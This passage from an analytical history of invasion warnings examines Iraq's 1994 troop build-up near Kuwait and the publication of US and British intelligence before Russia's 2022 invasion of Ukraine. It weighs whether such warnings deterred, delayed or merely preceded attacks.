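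Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, thought this force was large enough to overrun Kuwait or to seize a disputed area, such as the Rumaila oil field or the islands of Bubiyan and Warba. It was smaller than the 1990 invasion force, in which three Republican Guard divisions and part of a fourth led the attack, with seven more divisions behind them. But Kuwait had only 11,000 to 18,000 men and 170 tanks. Camp Doha, the American base outside Kuwait City, held about 500 soldiers and 1,200 civilian contractors, and General Binford Peay, who headed US Central Command, discussed evacuating it.

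The Americans had no informant who could explain what the divisions were for, so analysts relied on Saddam's past behaviour and generally assumed that he was hostile. William Perry, the defence secretary, called the build-up almost identical to that of 1990 and said that the United States "dare not assume anything other than" preparations for another invasion. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to send troops, but it is not evidence of what Saddam planned.

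The American colonel in charge of Camp Doha was much less alarmed. He went ahead with a unit picnic on 8 October, with the ambassador as a guest, while Kuwaitis queued for petrol. He later said he had thought the Iraqis lacked the command arrangements and support to attack successfully. He had not seen the satellite pictures available to Peay's staff, so his calm is weak evidence. But he was right to consider command and support, because a real offensive differs most from a show of force in its supply and command.

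### Operation Vigilant Warrior

The American deployment, Operation Vigilant Warrior, began before the U.S. government had determined what Saddam wanted. Its main steps are listed below beside Iraq's, mostly using Moger and Herr's dates.

| Date in 1994 | Iraq | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Two Hammurabi brigades are at an airfield near Basra | Clinton and Perry warn Iraq in public, and an aircraft carrier heads for the Red Sea |
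| 8 October | A brigade stands 20 km from the border | Clinton orders in the carrier's battle group, ships with cruise missiles, marines, a mechanised task force and crews for Patriot missiles |
| 9 October | The Al-Nida Division is still travelling south | American television reports a major deployment of ground troops |
| 10 October | Iraq announces that the Republican Guard will pull back | The first companies land in Kuwait, and Clinton announces 350 more aircraft |
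| 13 October | The Al-Nida halts on its way north | Russia's foreign minister makes a deal with Baghdad |
| 15 October | Most units are returning to their bases | The Security Council passes Resolution 949 |
| 31 October | | American strength in the region peaks at 28,952 |

The first companies could arrive so quickly because the US Army had kept tanks, armoured vehicles and howitzers at Camp Doha since the 1991 war. The soldiers flew from Georgia without heavy equipment, collected it there and were in the desert within forty-eight hours. Their battalion had just finished an exercise in Kuwait with the same vehicles. In 1961, during Operation Vantage, Britain had to bring most of its force from a distance and had also worried about the few days before it arrived.

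Even so, only about 300 men of the leading task force had landed when Iraq made its announcement. Peay admitted privately on 16 October that Kuwait had been vulnerable from the 7th to the 10th and that the United States could have done little to stop an attack then. The aircraft already patrolling southern Iraq were there to enforce a ban on Iraqi flights and lacked the equipment to stop tanks.

The United States was promising far more troops than it had in place. Stars and Stripes (1994), the American forces' newspaper, reported on 12 October that Clinton had ordered 54,000 troops to the region and put 15,000 on standby. Britain offered 4,000 marines, and Britain and France sent warships. Only about half of the 54,000 arrived, including some 7,000 from the Army, because the deployment slowed as the Iraqis left. Eight aircraft carrying transport troops turned back over the Atlantic to save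 money, then turned round again because the chairman of the joint chiefs did not want to signal that the crisis was over. Clinton eventually cancelled the deployment of 18,000 marines and released 156,000 other people from alert.

### Iraq pulls back and recognises Kuwait

On 10 October the Iraqi News Agency reported that the Republican Guard would move to the rear to complete its training. It said the decision took account of Iraq's contacts with other countries and the concern they had shown. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said the troops were "already on the move".

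Reconnaissance that day did not support his claim. A British Tornado photographed more than a hundred T-72 tanks near the demilitarised zone, and Peay told his commanders to disregard the reports of a withdrawal. Iraq had falsely announced withdrawals during its occupation of Kuwait. Suspicion grew when the Al-Nida stopped at An Nasiriyah, about 200 kilometres north-west of Basra, but the Defense Intelligence Agency attributed the halt to transport problems. The division resumed moving north on 18 October.

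Resolution 949, which the Council passed unanimously, demanded that Iraq send the units back where they came from and forbade it to threaten its neighbours with its forces or build up its army in the south again. On 20 October the United States and Britain told Baghdad that they would use force against any new build-up south of the 32nd parallel. Before the resolution, Iraq had broken no UN rule by moving its own divisions within its own territory. Afterwards, moving them south again would itself be a breach, and the Americans would not have to work out Iraq's purpose before responding.

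On 13 October Iraq promised the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, that it would recognise Kuwait and the new border in return for renewed Russian efforts to end the sanctions. Clinton was still complaining on 27 October that Iraq had not done so. Iraq recognised both in November, formally giving up the claim to Kuwait that Qasim had pressed in 1961, but the sanctions remained.

### What the defectors said

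Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran Iraq's secret weapons programmes until he fled to Jordan in August 1995. That December a British minister, Baroness Chalker, told the House of Lords that, according to Kamel's comments to the press, Saddam had ordered the troops massing near the border in October 1994 to loot Kuwait. She said this "firmly suggests that Iraq intended to move forces across the border".

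A dated order from Saddam, reported by a member of his cabinet, would be strong evidence, but Hansard has only a minister's one-sentence summary of remarks to journalists. The summary does not include how Kamel knew of the order or whether it depended on a further decision. The minister also had a reason to welcome the claim, since she went on to praise British forces for their part in deterring "this aggressive act".

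Kamel's more detailed story is about a plan for 1995, so it is not evidence about October 1994. In the Associated Press' *Iraq Invasion Thwarted, Aide Says*, he said Saddam had planned to invade Kuwait and eastern Saudi Arabia in August 1995 but called it off because Kamel defected. His brother, who fled with him, gave a similar account. According to Deseret News, he said the regime had asked retired generals to identify the mistakes of 1990 and had started storing fuel.

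The 1995 story also makes Kamel a less convincing witness to the earlier crisis. It credited him with saving two countries when he needed friends abroad, and Perry said in August 1995 that unusual troop movements gave no reason to think Iraq was planning an invasion. Perry added that the October 1994 movements had been quite different and clearly pointed to an invasion, but he was relying on the same evidence of troop movements as everyone else.

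People also name Wafiq al-Samarrai, a major general in Iraqi military intelligence, as a witness to an invasion plan. He reached the Kurdish north in early December 1994 and began broadcasting against Saddam. Baram (1995), in *An Iraqi General Defects*, lists the subjects he raised in his first interviews. They include the killing of Kurds, the 1991 uprising, Iraq's weapons and the effect of the sanctions, but not a plan to attack Kuwait that October. Samarrai was then urging Arab leaders to intervene in Iraq, and news that Saddam had nearly invaded Kuwait again would have helped him, so the omission is odd if he knew of such a plan.

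He may have spoken about it later, or he may not have known, since Baram notes that his specialty was the Iranian army and that the services limited what each officer knew. Baram also finds his record on Iraq's arsenal uneven. Neither defector's testimony establishes what the Iraqi divisions would have done without the American reinforcement.

### The case for a coercive display

Several people suspected at the time that Saddam was only applying pressure. On 8 October Stephen Grummon, a State Department planner on leave at the Washington Institute, judged Iraq's actions "more political than military", meant to draw attention to the sanctions and divide the Security Council. At a White House briefing (1994), a senior official linked a threatening statement from Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's highest body, to the report due on 10 October. Stars and Stripes also mentioned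 talk that the build-up was meant to force an end to the sanctions.

Herr rejects this explanation and two others. One of the others was that Saddam wanted to keep restless troops busy or crush a revolt, but American intelligence saw no sign of either. The other was that he wanted to impress the Iraqi public by defying the Americans, but the Iraqi press hardly mentioned the movements until he had called them off. Herr concludes that Saddam was preparing to seize a piece of Kuwait, such as the Rumaila field, and trade it for relief from the sanctions.

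Herr's argument that Saddam was not bluffing has some force. Saddam had spent the summer winning over France, Russia and China, and a threat to Kuwait was bound to undo that work. If he had only been bluffing, he could have waited to see what the Council did with Ekeus's report. Herr reasons that a leader who ran all the political risks of a military operation must have wanted its gains as well.

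That last step assumes that Saddam could foresee the consequences of a bluff but not of an attack. Seizing Kuwaiti territory was far more certain to lose him French and Russian support than massing troops near the border, and might have restarted the war of 1991. Herr may also have wanted the threat to be real. He was looking for lessons about deterrence, and acknowledges that a convincing argument for a planned attack would make his conclusions more relevant.

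The visibility of Iraq's preparations also suggests a display rather than an invasion. Unlike Moscow in 1980, Saddam could expect Washington to notice them, because British and American aircraft were patrolling southern Iraq. Between 2,000 and 3,000 civilians, including Palestinians and stateless people, turned up near the border at the same time as the troops. According to Hansard, they seem to have come from various parts of Iraq, and the British saw no sign that they were armed. They look more like part of a political demonstration than an invasion, although Iraq might have used them as a pretext for invading.

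Some of the evidence fits less well with the idea that Iraq's troop movements were a display. An Iraqi diplomat in Brussels denied on 7 October that any units had moved towards Kuwait, which is odd if Baghdad wanted the world to notice. The units also carried supplies that would have been useful in an attack. But troops camping in the desert need food and fuel in any case, and a threat without ammunition would not have been credible for long.

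### What Saddam told his advisers

The most direct evidence of the purpose of Iraq's troop movement towards Kuwait is a recorded meeting, printed in part in *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) and dated there to about 9 or 10 October 1994. Saddam reminds his colleagues of meetings over the previous couple of months at which, he says, they concluded that if the sanctions were not lifted on the tenth, "then we have to proceed to a crisis", which might "create new horizons". Just before this, the group had been discussing a report that George Shultz, a former American secretary of state, might act as an intermediary.

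Woods and colleagues read this as a plan to force negotiations. Saddam expected the deployment to cause an international crisis that would lead to concessions for Iraq. He spoke publicly of a "crossing to the other bank" and said it would happen in 1995.

The recording also weakens Herr's point about timing. Saddam did not wait for the Council's verdict because he and his advisers had decided weeks earlier what to do if it went against them. Moving the divisions in early October meant the crisis would peak when Ekeus reported.

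Earlier recordings in the collection show Saddam thinking along similar lines. In autumn 1991, during a dispute about UN surveillance flights, he told his advisers that "we are not at a stage to enter a war" but should at least harass the enemy. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry, and Saddam called the confrontation good practice for the leadership, the people and the party. The inspectors got in after the United States began preparing to bomb. He was used to provoking confrontations and backing down before they became wars, and October 1994 fits that pattern.

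One reason not to rely too heavily on the October recording is its translation. Chardell (2023), a historian who worked with the captured recordings, calls the English versions poor and says that most come without the Arabic originals. "Proceed to a crisis" may be a loose translation of something more definite or more vague.

Nobody knows, either, whether the meeting took place before or after Saddam decided to withdraw. If he had just backed down, he would have had good reason to tell his colleagues that he had only ever wanted a crisis. But he cited earlier meetings, which some of the men in the room had presumably attended, so he is less likely to have made this up.

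Finally, Saddam may have hidden a plan to attack from the people in that room. According to a Washington Institute summary of the captured materials, he told his leadership council about the 1990 invasion of Kuwait only four hours before the troops crossed the border. Silence about an attack in October 1994 would therefore be weak evidence that he had no such plan. A crisis meant to extract concessions could also have included a small land grab, as Herr supposed.

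The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after 2003 and questioned Saddam and his officials, concluded that economic difficulties were his main motive for invading Kuwait in 1990. He was short of money again in 1994, which could explain either a bluff or a second invasion.

### Was it the reinforcement that turned him back?

In his letter to Congress, Clinton says that Iraq began ordering its forces back "in response to these measures", and he includes the deployment of more than 500 aircraft on 10 October among them. The part about the aircraft cannot be right as it stands, because he was already mentioning Iraq's promise to withdraw when he announced additional aircraft on television that evening. The Institute for Palestine Studies gives the same order of events in its chronology for the day.

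The earlier measures did come in time. On 7 October, with more than 20,000 American troops in Haiti, Clinton publicly warned Saddam that the United States was "not otherwise occupied" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The first deployment orders followed on the 8th. On the 9th, at 11 a.m. in Washington and early evening in Baghdad, CNN reported that a large ground force was on its way. The Al-Nida's trains were still heading south at the time, and Iraqi leaders followed CNN closely. Iraq announced the withdrawal the next day.

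Nobody has published the order to withdraw, so its exact hour is unknown. But Saddam is unlikely to have decided to pull the Republican Guard back before the 9th, while a whole division was still moving towards the border. He therefore almost certainly knew that the Americans were coming when he gave the order, though most of the promised troops had not yet arrived.

It is harder to say whether that knowledge changed his mind. Edward Fugit, Peay's political adviser, told Herr that Clinton's public statements deterred Saddam. Within three weeks, the Washington Institute's *Russian and French Policy Toward Iraq* (1994) concluded more generally that the more forceful the American action, the more likely Saddam was to back down. Both inferred the cause from the order of events, but Iraq came under other pressure in the same few days. On 10 October King Hussein of Jordan and the Palestinian leader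 Yasser Arafat, under American pressure, joined other Arab states in criticising Iraq. The Iraqi build-up was also hardening the Security Council against lifting the sanctions, so if Saddam meant it only as a display, it was already working against him. Kozyrev's deal cannot explain Iraq's announcement that it would withdraw, because it came three days later, though it may have helped to keep the divisions moving north.

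On the evidence so far, Saddam had not ordered an invasion. Kamel's remark about looting is the only direct testimony that he had, and Saddam's own explanation to his advisers is better evidence. Moger, who had access to many of the American military's papers, says only that the United States "may have" deterred aggression, and notes that this assumes Saddam meant to attack. There is a serious possibility that Saddam would have taken an oil field or an island if the world had merely protested, since he had attacked Kuwait four years earlier when no American troops stood in the way. But he did not attack in the days when Kuwait was weakest, although his own units were still arriving then.

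Saddam learned of the American response in time to react, and it very probably hastened his withdrawal. If he wanted only a crisis, the reinforcement changed how long he kept the divisions at the border, and the warning of an invasion was a false alarm. If he was waiting to see whether anyone would defend Kuwait, the warning was self-negating. A false alarm is more likely, but a self-negating warning is much more plausible here than in Israel in May 1973, because Saddam had the troops within a few hours of the border and turned them back within a day of learning that the Americans were coming in strength.

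## Published intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22

In the winter of 2021–22 the American and British governments published secret intelligence about Russian preparations to invade Ukraine, partly in the hope of preventing the invasion. Russia invaded anyway on 24 February 2022, so the warning of invasion was not self-negating. Unlike in the four earlier crises, nobody disputes that an attack was coming. The two governments also predicted staged provocations and particular dates, among other smaller things, and some of these did not happen as predicted. American officials have since claimed that the publicity delayed the attack.

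### How Washington decided to publish

Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and supported separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, ever since. In April 2021 it massed troops near the border, then sent most of them home. The Intercept (2022) reported that some soldiers and equipment stayed behind, and that American analysts realised this would make a later build-up quicker. The April deployment had looked like intimidation at the time, so people who expected the autumn build-up to end the same way had a recent precedent.

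American intelligence agencies knew much more by the autumn. *Out of the Shadows* (Frank Leith Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes a mid-October briefing for President Joe Biden that drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the joint chiefs, told Biden that Russia would attack on several fronts at once in the winter, when frozen ground favoured tanks. Its forces expected to take Kyiv in a few days and install a friendly government.

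In early November Biden sent CIA director William Burns, a former ambassador to Russia, to Moscow. President Vladimir Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so Burns spoke to him by telephone. He told Putin what Washington had seen and described the consequences of an invasion. Massicot (2023) recounts that Burns and the American ambassador also met Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser to Putin. Patrushev did not mention the invasion, but Burns took his stare to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted. An official quoted in the BBC's *Ukraine* says some Russian officials first heard from Burns that their country might be serious about attacking.

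Accounts differ on whether Putin had already decided to invade. According to Jones, Burns came home believing he had. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in December that Putin had not yet decided, and Biden did not say he was convinced until 18 February. If Burns was right, everything Washington published was an attempt to reverse a decision Putin had already made.

Burns made no progress in Moscow, and most European governments did not believe the American briefings. Biden then told his intelligence chiefs to share more of what they knew and to make some of it public. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how White House staff chose the facts they wanted to publish and the intelligence agencies agreed on wording that hid how they had obtained them. Staff then added commercial satellite photographs of the same troops. Many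 intelligence officers disliked the practice because Moscow could learn something from each disclosure about where its secrets were leaking.

People who took part in the campaign or studied it disagree about its main purpose. Jones puts deterring Putin first among Biden's immediate goals. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, considers deterrence secondary to convincing allies. Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, said in an interview quoted in emptywheel's *The Biden Administration Staved Off Russia's First Round of Infowar on Ukraine* (2023) that officials wanted to "discredit any attempt by Russia to portray this as a just war". All three purposes were probably genuine, but after the invasion on 24 February officials had a reason to stress the two that had been more successful.

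### What the two governments published

The first big disclosure appeared in the Washington Post on 3 December 2021. Officials gave the newspaper a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. They said Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with up to 100 battalion tactical groups (mixed units of infantry, tanks and artillery) and about 175,000 troops. Half of those groups were already in place. Anyone with commercial satellite imagery could check the claims about troops but not those about plans.

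On 14 January, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that Russia had positioned operatives to carry out a false-flag operation in eastern Ukraine, meaning an attack on Russians or Russian speakers that Moscow would blame on Kyiv. He added that Russian propagandists were already inventing Ukrainian provocations.

The next disclosures concerned an alleged Russian plan to replace the Ukrainian government. On 20 January the United States named four Ukrainians, two of them sitting MPs, who it said were working for Russian intelligence. Two days later Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, said in *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022) that Moscow wanted a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv and was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP. Murayev replied that Russia had barred him as a security threat and had frozen his father's assets, according to The Philadelphia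 Inquirer's *British government warns of a Russian plot to install pro-Kremlin leader* (2022).

The sanctions against Murayev make him an odd choice, but he owned a pro-Russian television channel, and he would have denied the plan whether or not he knew of it. Russia's advance on Kyiv a month later supports the British claim that Moscow meant to replace the government, but does not show that Murayev was its candidate.

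On 28 January officials disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals near the border and moving blood supplies there. The field hospitals were as ambiguous as those planned for Poland in 1980. The blood was a better indicator of an invasion because it spoils within weeks, and an army that only wants to frighten its neighbour has little reason to move it forward.

The most elaborate allegation came on 3 February, when Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack with explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. He called the film "one possible option" (U.S. State Department, *State Department Press Briefing*, 2022), so he would not have been wrong if Russia had chosen another. Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports that he hoped publication would deter Russia from going through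 with it. When a reporter asked for evidence, Price repeated the allegation, and the exchange spread widely online. British officials said their own analysis agreed.

By mid-February officials were discussing possible dates for an invasion. Russia announced that it was withdrawing some units, but on February 16th American officials said it had instead added perhaps 7,000 troops. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council the next day that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one".

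### Why publicity did not stop the invasion

Putin knew more than three months before the invasion that Washington had discovered his plan. Unlike Qasim in 1961, he had plenty of time to react, but he invaded anyway.

Publishing an attack plan removes the element of surprise, as Burns's trip was partly meant to do. But Russia had done little to hide its troops, and Putin expected to win quickly even against a forewarned country. The publicity could therefore deter him only if it made the threatened punishment more believable or more severe. Michaels (2025), in *Deterrence Warning Messages*, compares the warnings that Western governments and organisations gave from November onwards and finds that the threats barely grew stronger as the Russian force grew. Governments spoke of severe consequences, mainly economic ones, but avoided even hinting that they might intervene.

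Biden had decided early on that the United States would not fight Russia over Ukraine. On 7 December he told Putin that an invasion would bring severe economic costs and oblige NATO to send Kyiv more defensive weapons. According to Jones, Putin thought Europe would be too distracted to agree on sanctions. Germany was changing chancellors, the French president faced an election, and both countries' neighbours depended on Russian gas. Putin had also built up financial reserves.

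Michaels thinks that clearer and better-timed threats improve the chances of deterrence, but accepts that it is difficult or impossible to prove that a stronger message would have prevented any particular war. Huminski argues that nothing short of surrender by Kyiv would have stopped Putin. That claim is also a counterfactual, and it suits the governments that failed to stop him. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Putin had already allowed for the penalties Washington was willing to threaten.

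Before the invasion, a writer for Przystanek Historia, a site run by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, compared the American warnings with Carter's publicity about Poland in December 1980. In both crises the United States announced an imminent invasion, consulted its allies and made clear that it would not fight. Biden's officials went much further, publishing for almost three months instead of a few days and releasing troop numbers, names and details of an alleged plot to film a staged attack, some of which outsiders could check. Carter got the better result, but Soviet leaders could press their Polish partners to act for them. Putin had no government in Kyiv that would do what he wanted, and he expected little resistance. The difference in outcome is therefore weak evidence about which method of publicity works better.

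### Did it buy a week?

Kirby told Calabresi that the publicity had at least delayed the attack: "We know it bought at least a week." Blinken was also convinced that publicly calling Putin out had delayed the invasion. Jones agrees that there was a delay and says it gave the United States time to help Ukraine prepare and to organise NATO.

Jones explains the delay using a theory from John Boyd, an American air force colonel, who argued that an opponent who is repeatedly surprised becomes distrustful and decides more slowly. This may well have happened in Moscow. American intercepts reportedly showed Russian officers disturbed to find their plans in the news, and Russia's security services presumably spent time looking for the source. But Boyd's theory only describes how publicity could cause a delay, and the delay itself still has to be proven.

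Testing whether publicity delayed the invasion requires knowing when Putin originally meant to attack. On 10 February American intelligence agencies told the White House that the signs pointed to about the 16th or 17th. The invasion came seven or eight days later, which may be the basis for Kirby's claim of a week's delay. But if the forecast was wrong, there was no delay. American officials had earlier thought an attack on 20 January likely, and by the same reasoning publicity would have delayed the invasion by five weeks.

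The date has several other possible explanations. The Russian force was still growing in mid-February, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service had estimated that it would be ready only in the second half of the month. The Winter Olympics in Beijing ended on 20 February, and Putin had good reason not to spoil them for China, whose support he needed. His political preparations also took time. Russia's parliament was discussing recognition of the two separatist regions in early February, and Putin recognised them on 21 February, three days before the attack. He may also just have hesitated, as American analysts had expected.

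The weather slightly supports the claim that the invasion was delayed. If Milley was right that Russia wanted frozen ground for its tanks, waiting until late February was a disadvantage, so something probably kept Putin from invading earlier. But the publicity given to the intelligence is only one possible reason.

Evidence from the Russian side is too thin to settle the question. Jones relies on Western sources, and most of what they report about the Kremlin comes from American officials describing intercepts. Those officials wanted the campaign to look effective. Massicot notes that the Kremlin knew its plans had been exposed, but Putin still denied his intentions to his own troops. American analysts were puzzled at the time to find Russian field commanders without orders. This shows that Putin valued secrecy, but he might have kept his commanders in the dark even if Washington had said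 nothing. None of these accounts has a dated sequence of Russian orders with the reasons for any change, which would be much better evidence.

Publicity may have cost Putin some days, but Kirby had no public basis for saying "we know".

### The trap in naming a date

American and Ukrainian officials gave several forecasts of when the attack would come.

| When they gave it | Who gave it | When they expected the attack |
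|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2021 | Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's head of military intelligence | January or February |
| 3 December 2021 | American officials, in the Washington Post | Early 2022 |
| 10 February 2022 | American intelligence agencies, in private | About 16 or 17 February |
| 11 February 2022 | Sullivan, at the White House | "Any day now" |
| 18 February 2022 | Biden | The coming days |
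| Last days before the attack | American officials, to Kyiv | Within 48 hours |

The forecasts that Russia would invade were right, but the one that gave an exact date, 16 February, was about a week early. Biden passed that date to allied leaders, and it soon reached the press. President Volodymyr Zelensky responded by declaring the 16th a day of national unity. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, mockingly asked Western newspapers for a schedule of the year's invasions so that she could plan her holiday. When no invasion came that day, people who had doubted the forecasts seemed to have been proved right, and Russia's announcement that some units were going home strengthened that impression.

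The date was the weakest part of the forecast. Preparing an invasion takes months and leaves traces, but once the troops are in position their leader can give the order a few hours beforehand or put it off for a week. The date was also the easiest part for Putin to falsify, because he only had to wait, whereas disproving the claim that he was preparing an invasion would have required sending more than 150,000 troops home. Nobody knows whether he waited for that reason, but publishing a date gives an adversary this easy way to make the forecast wrong.

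The quiet on 16 February was weak evidence against the warning, because the troops were still there and more were arriving. Sceptics who gave it great weight were repeating the Israeli mistake of summer 1973. In 2023, more than a year into the war, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was still counting the missed dates against the Americans and British, saying they had got the timing right after getting it wrong on earlier occasions.

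Jones describes how the administration adapted by giving a range of dates instead of a single date, and then no date. This protected its credibility, but the people in danger needed a date most. Ukraine could not keep its reservists mobilized and its economy half-closed for months based on a warning of an invasion in "early 2022".

If Putin had called off the attack on 23 February, almost all the published evidence, including the troops, blood supplies and intercepts, would have been the same. But many people would have concluded that the Americans had repeated their error over Iraq's weapons in 2003, that Zelensky had been right to complain about panic, and that the French generals had been right to think an invasion too costly for Russia. The warning was accurate enough to deserve belief on 23 February, but people gave it credit because Russia invaded.

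### Did it spoil the pretexts?

Huminski thinks the warnings may have prevented some of the planned false-flag operations, but Calabresi writes that Russia went ahead with its plan. On 18 February an explosion shook separatist-held Donetsk, and the separatists' leaders called on Moscow to intervene. Jones describes a car bombing in the Donbas that Russia blamed on Ukraine, and a false claim that Ukrainians were staging a radioactive incident.

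Both accounts may be partly right, since Moscow could have dropped an elaborate film and used cruder incidents instead. Price's warning may have succeeded by leading Russia to abandon the film, or it may have been a false alarm about one of many ideas that Russian officers never meant to carry out. Price gave reporters no evidence to distinguish these possibilities. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext*, officials said they were protecting the sources and methods behind the claim.

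Russia's provocations gave it no diplomatic cover in the West, as Calabresi notes, and journalists who had read the warnings were suspicious of the provocations from the start. The warnings were only part of the reason. Russia's enormous army on the border also made a story of Ukrainian aggression hard to believe, and independent researchers checked videos and troop movements against commercial satellite images and social media.

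Huminski finds the campaign much less successful outside the West, including in China and India. Officials told the BBC that publicity had left Moscow unable to justify the war to its own people as well as to foreigners, but they gave no evidence about Russian opinion, and few Russians probably learned about the film from an American press conference. Huminski also points out that the argument assumes Russia needed a pretext and meant it for Western audiences. Putin invaded after his provocations had failed to convince Western governments, so he evidently did not need them to believe him.

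### Why Paris and Berlin doubted, and what changed

Biden described the intelligence to the British, French, German and Italian leaders at a summit in Rome at the end of October 2021. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels. The British, Canadian and Baltic representatives agreed with her. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade, and argued that it had too few troops near the border to occupy Ukraine. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, or feared that a strong reaction would provoke an attack.

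These doubts had some basis. The force was too small for a long occupation, as the war later showed. The Americans would not show most allies their raw intelligence, and many Europeans remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons. Huminski adds that the European services probably had less access to the Kremlin, so they had little of their own to compare with the American reports.

General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, later said that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. According to American intercepts that Huminski quotes, some Russian officials also worried that a large invasion would be harder than Putin realised. French military intelligence accepted the American view only on the evening before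 the attack, and its chief lost his post within weeks. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to bring him out.

The publicity did not convince the two most important sceptics. But in late 2021, after a month of American briefings, the allies reached a useful compromise. They would plan together for a Russian invasion while still disagreeing about whether it would happen. Sceptics can agree to this because it doesn't require them to admit that they are wrong. David Elazar had taken much the same position in Israel in December 1972.

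Huminski concludes that the campaign at least laid the foundation for a faster response, and officials told the BBC much the same. The preparations make this credible. Sanctions on a major economy take time to draft, and the US Treasury had been working on them since December. Britain sent anti-tank weapons before the invasion, after officials had used the intelligence to argue for them. The United States moved about 3,000 troops to or within NATO's eastern members and Germany in early February.

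The invasion did far more to unite the allies than anything published beforehand. A former American intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief points out that governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and greatly increased the supply of lethal weapons only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The officer considers the warning early and correct, but the response late and wrong. Even without the winter's disclosures, the allies would probably have agreed on severe sanctions because of what they saw on television, but they would have taken longer to settle the details. Of the campaign's three aims, uniting the allies has the best evidence of success, although the preparations mattered more than any change of belief.

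### Kyiv

Zelensky heard the warnings earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. Blinken briefed him in Glasgow on 2 November. On 12 January, Burns told him in Kyiv that Russia planned to advance south from Belarus and seize the airport at Hostomel, north-west of the capital, as a base for airborne troops.

Zelensky and his advisers had reasons to hold back. They found the American information too vague at first and wondered why Washington was not sending better weapons if the danger was so great. They feared that mobilising would give Putin an excuse to attack. They also saw investors and ordinary people reacting to the headlines. In January Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", and Ukrainians put the economic cost of the scare at more than $15 billion. Zelensky later said that chaos before the invasion would have made people flee and left the country easier to defeat.

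That last argument has some merit. A warning that empties a capital causes some of the damage an attacker wants, and Ukraine would have suffered it for nothing if Putin had been bluffing. But Zelensky was held back by more than the economic argument, because he also thought until very late that Putin was bluffing. He later told journalists that he had taken the Russian moves for threats.

Ukraine's soldiers and intelligence officers took the danger more seriously. Budanov said publicly in November that his forecast almost matched the American one. The intelligence services drew up contingency plans and held an exercise in January. An American cyber team that arrived in December helped find malicious software in military and transport networks. General Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise sooner, but political leaders held him back.

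The largest omission in Ukraine's preparations was in the north. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, where they had been fighting for eight years, and treated the Russian troops in Belarus as a diversion. As a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one at the start. Its helicopters also achieved tactical surprise at Hostomel, six weeks after Burns had named the airport as a target.

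On 22 February American officials gave Dmytro Kuleba, the foreign minister, specific information about Russian units, targets and the order of attack, and he told Zelensky to prepare the country for war. Noah Reed and Jonathan Walberg write in The Diplomat's *Left on Read* that serious preparation began only hours before the attack. They think this still saved Ukraine's aircraft and air defences from complete destruction, but that acting weeks earlier would have helped far more. On Ikani's three dimensions, the warning was strong analytically and reached the right people, but fell short politically in Kyiv.

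Another American forecast, that Kyiv would fall within days, did not come true. A senior Ukrainian remembers hearing that the country would last four or five days. The forecast may have been partly self-negating, since weapons sent because of the intelligence helped the defenders and the surviving air defences helped to defeat the landing at Hostomel. But American analysts had also underestimated Ukrainians' will to fight, as the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted, and overestimated the Russian army, which had planned poorly and packed for a short campaign. Even without the final warning, Kyiv might have held out for longer than a few days.

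### Later uses of the technique

By 2024 White House officials were proposing about one disclosure a week, according to Calabresi. The case most like the earlier crises came in September 2023, when Serbia moved tanks, artillery and infantry towards Kosovo after armed Serbs killed a police officer there. On 29 September Washington announced declassified details of the build-up. European governments pressured Belgrade, Britain said it would send more troops to Kosovo, and the Serbian forces began pulling back within days.

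It is unclear whether the 2023 warning about Kosovo prevented a Serbian invasion, though officials present it as a success. One official told Calabresi only that they were worried Serbia "could be preparing" an invasion, and the account has no evidence of what Serbian leaders had decided. The publicity, the diplomacy and the British troops also came at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The Kosovo warning is an apparent false alarm of the same kind as the one over Kuwait in 1961.

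Disclosures about arms deals have had mixed results. Finer said in 2023 that publicity had deterred Chinese and Iranian arms deals with Russia. Publicity did not stop North Korea from arming Russia or Iran from supplying the Houthi movement in Yemen. Anyone can verify these failures because the weapons arrived, but the successes are much harder to check. Michaels argues more generally that scholars know which deterrent messages failed but can hardly identify any that worked.

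Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the White House published its forecast of how China might react, including missile launches. Officials wanted to make any retaliation less shocking and did not expect to prevent it. China did fire missiles. A forecast meant to reduce shock keeps its value when it comes true, so it avoids the problem with the February date.

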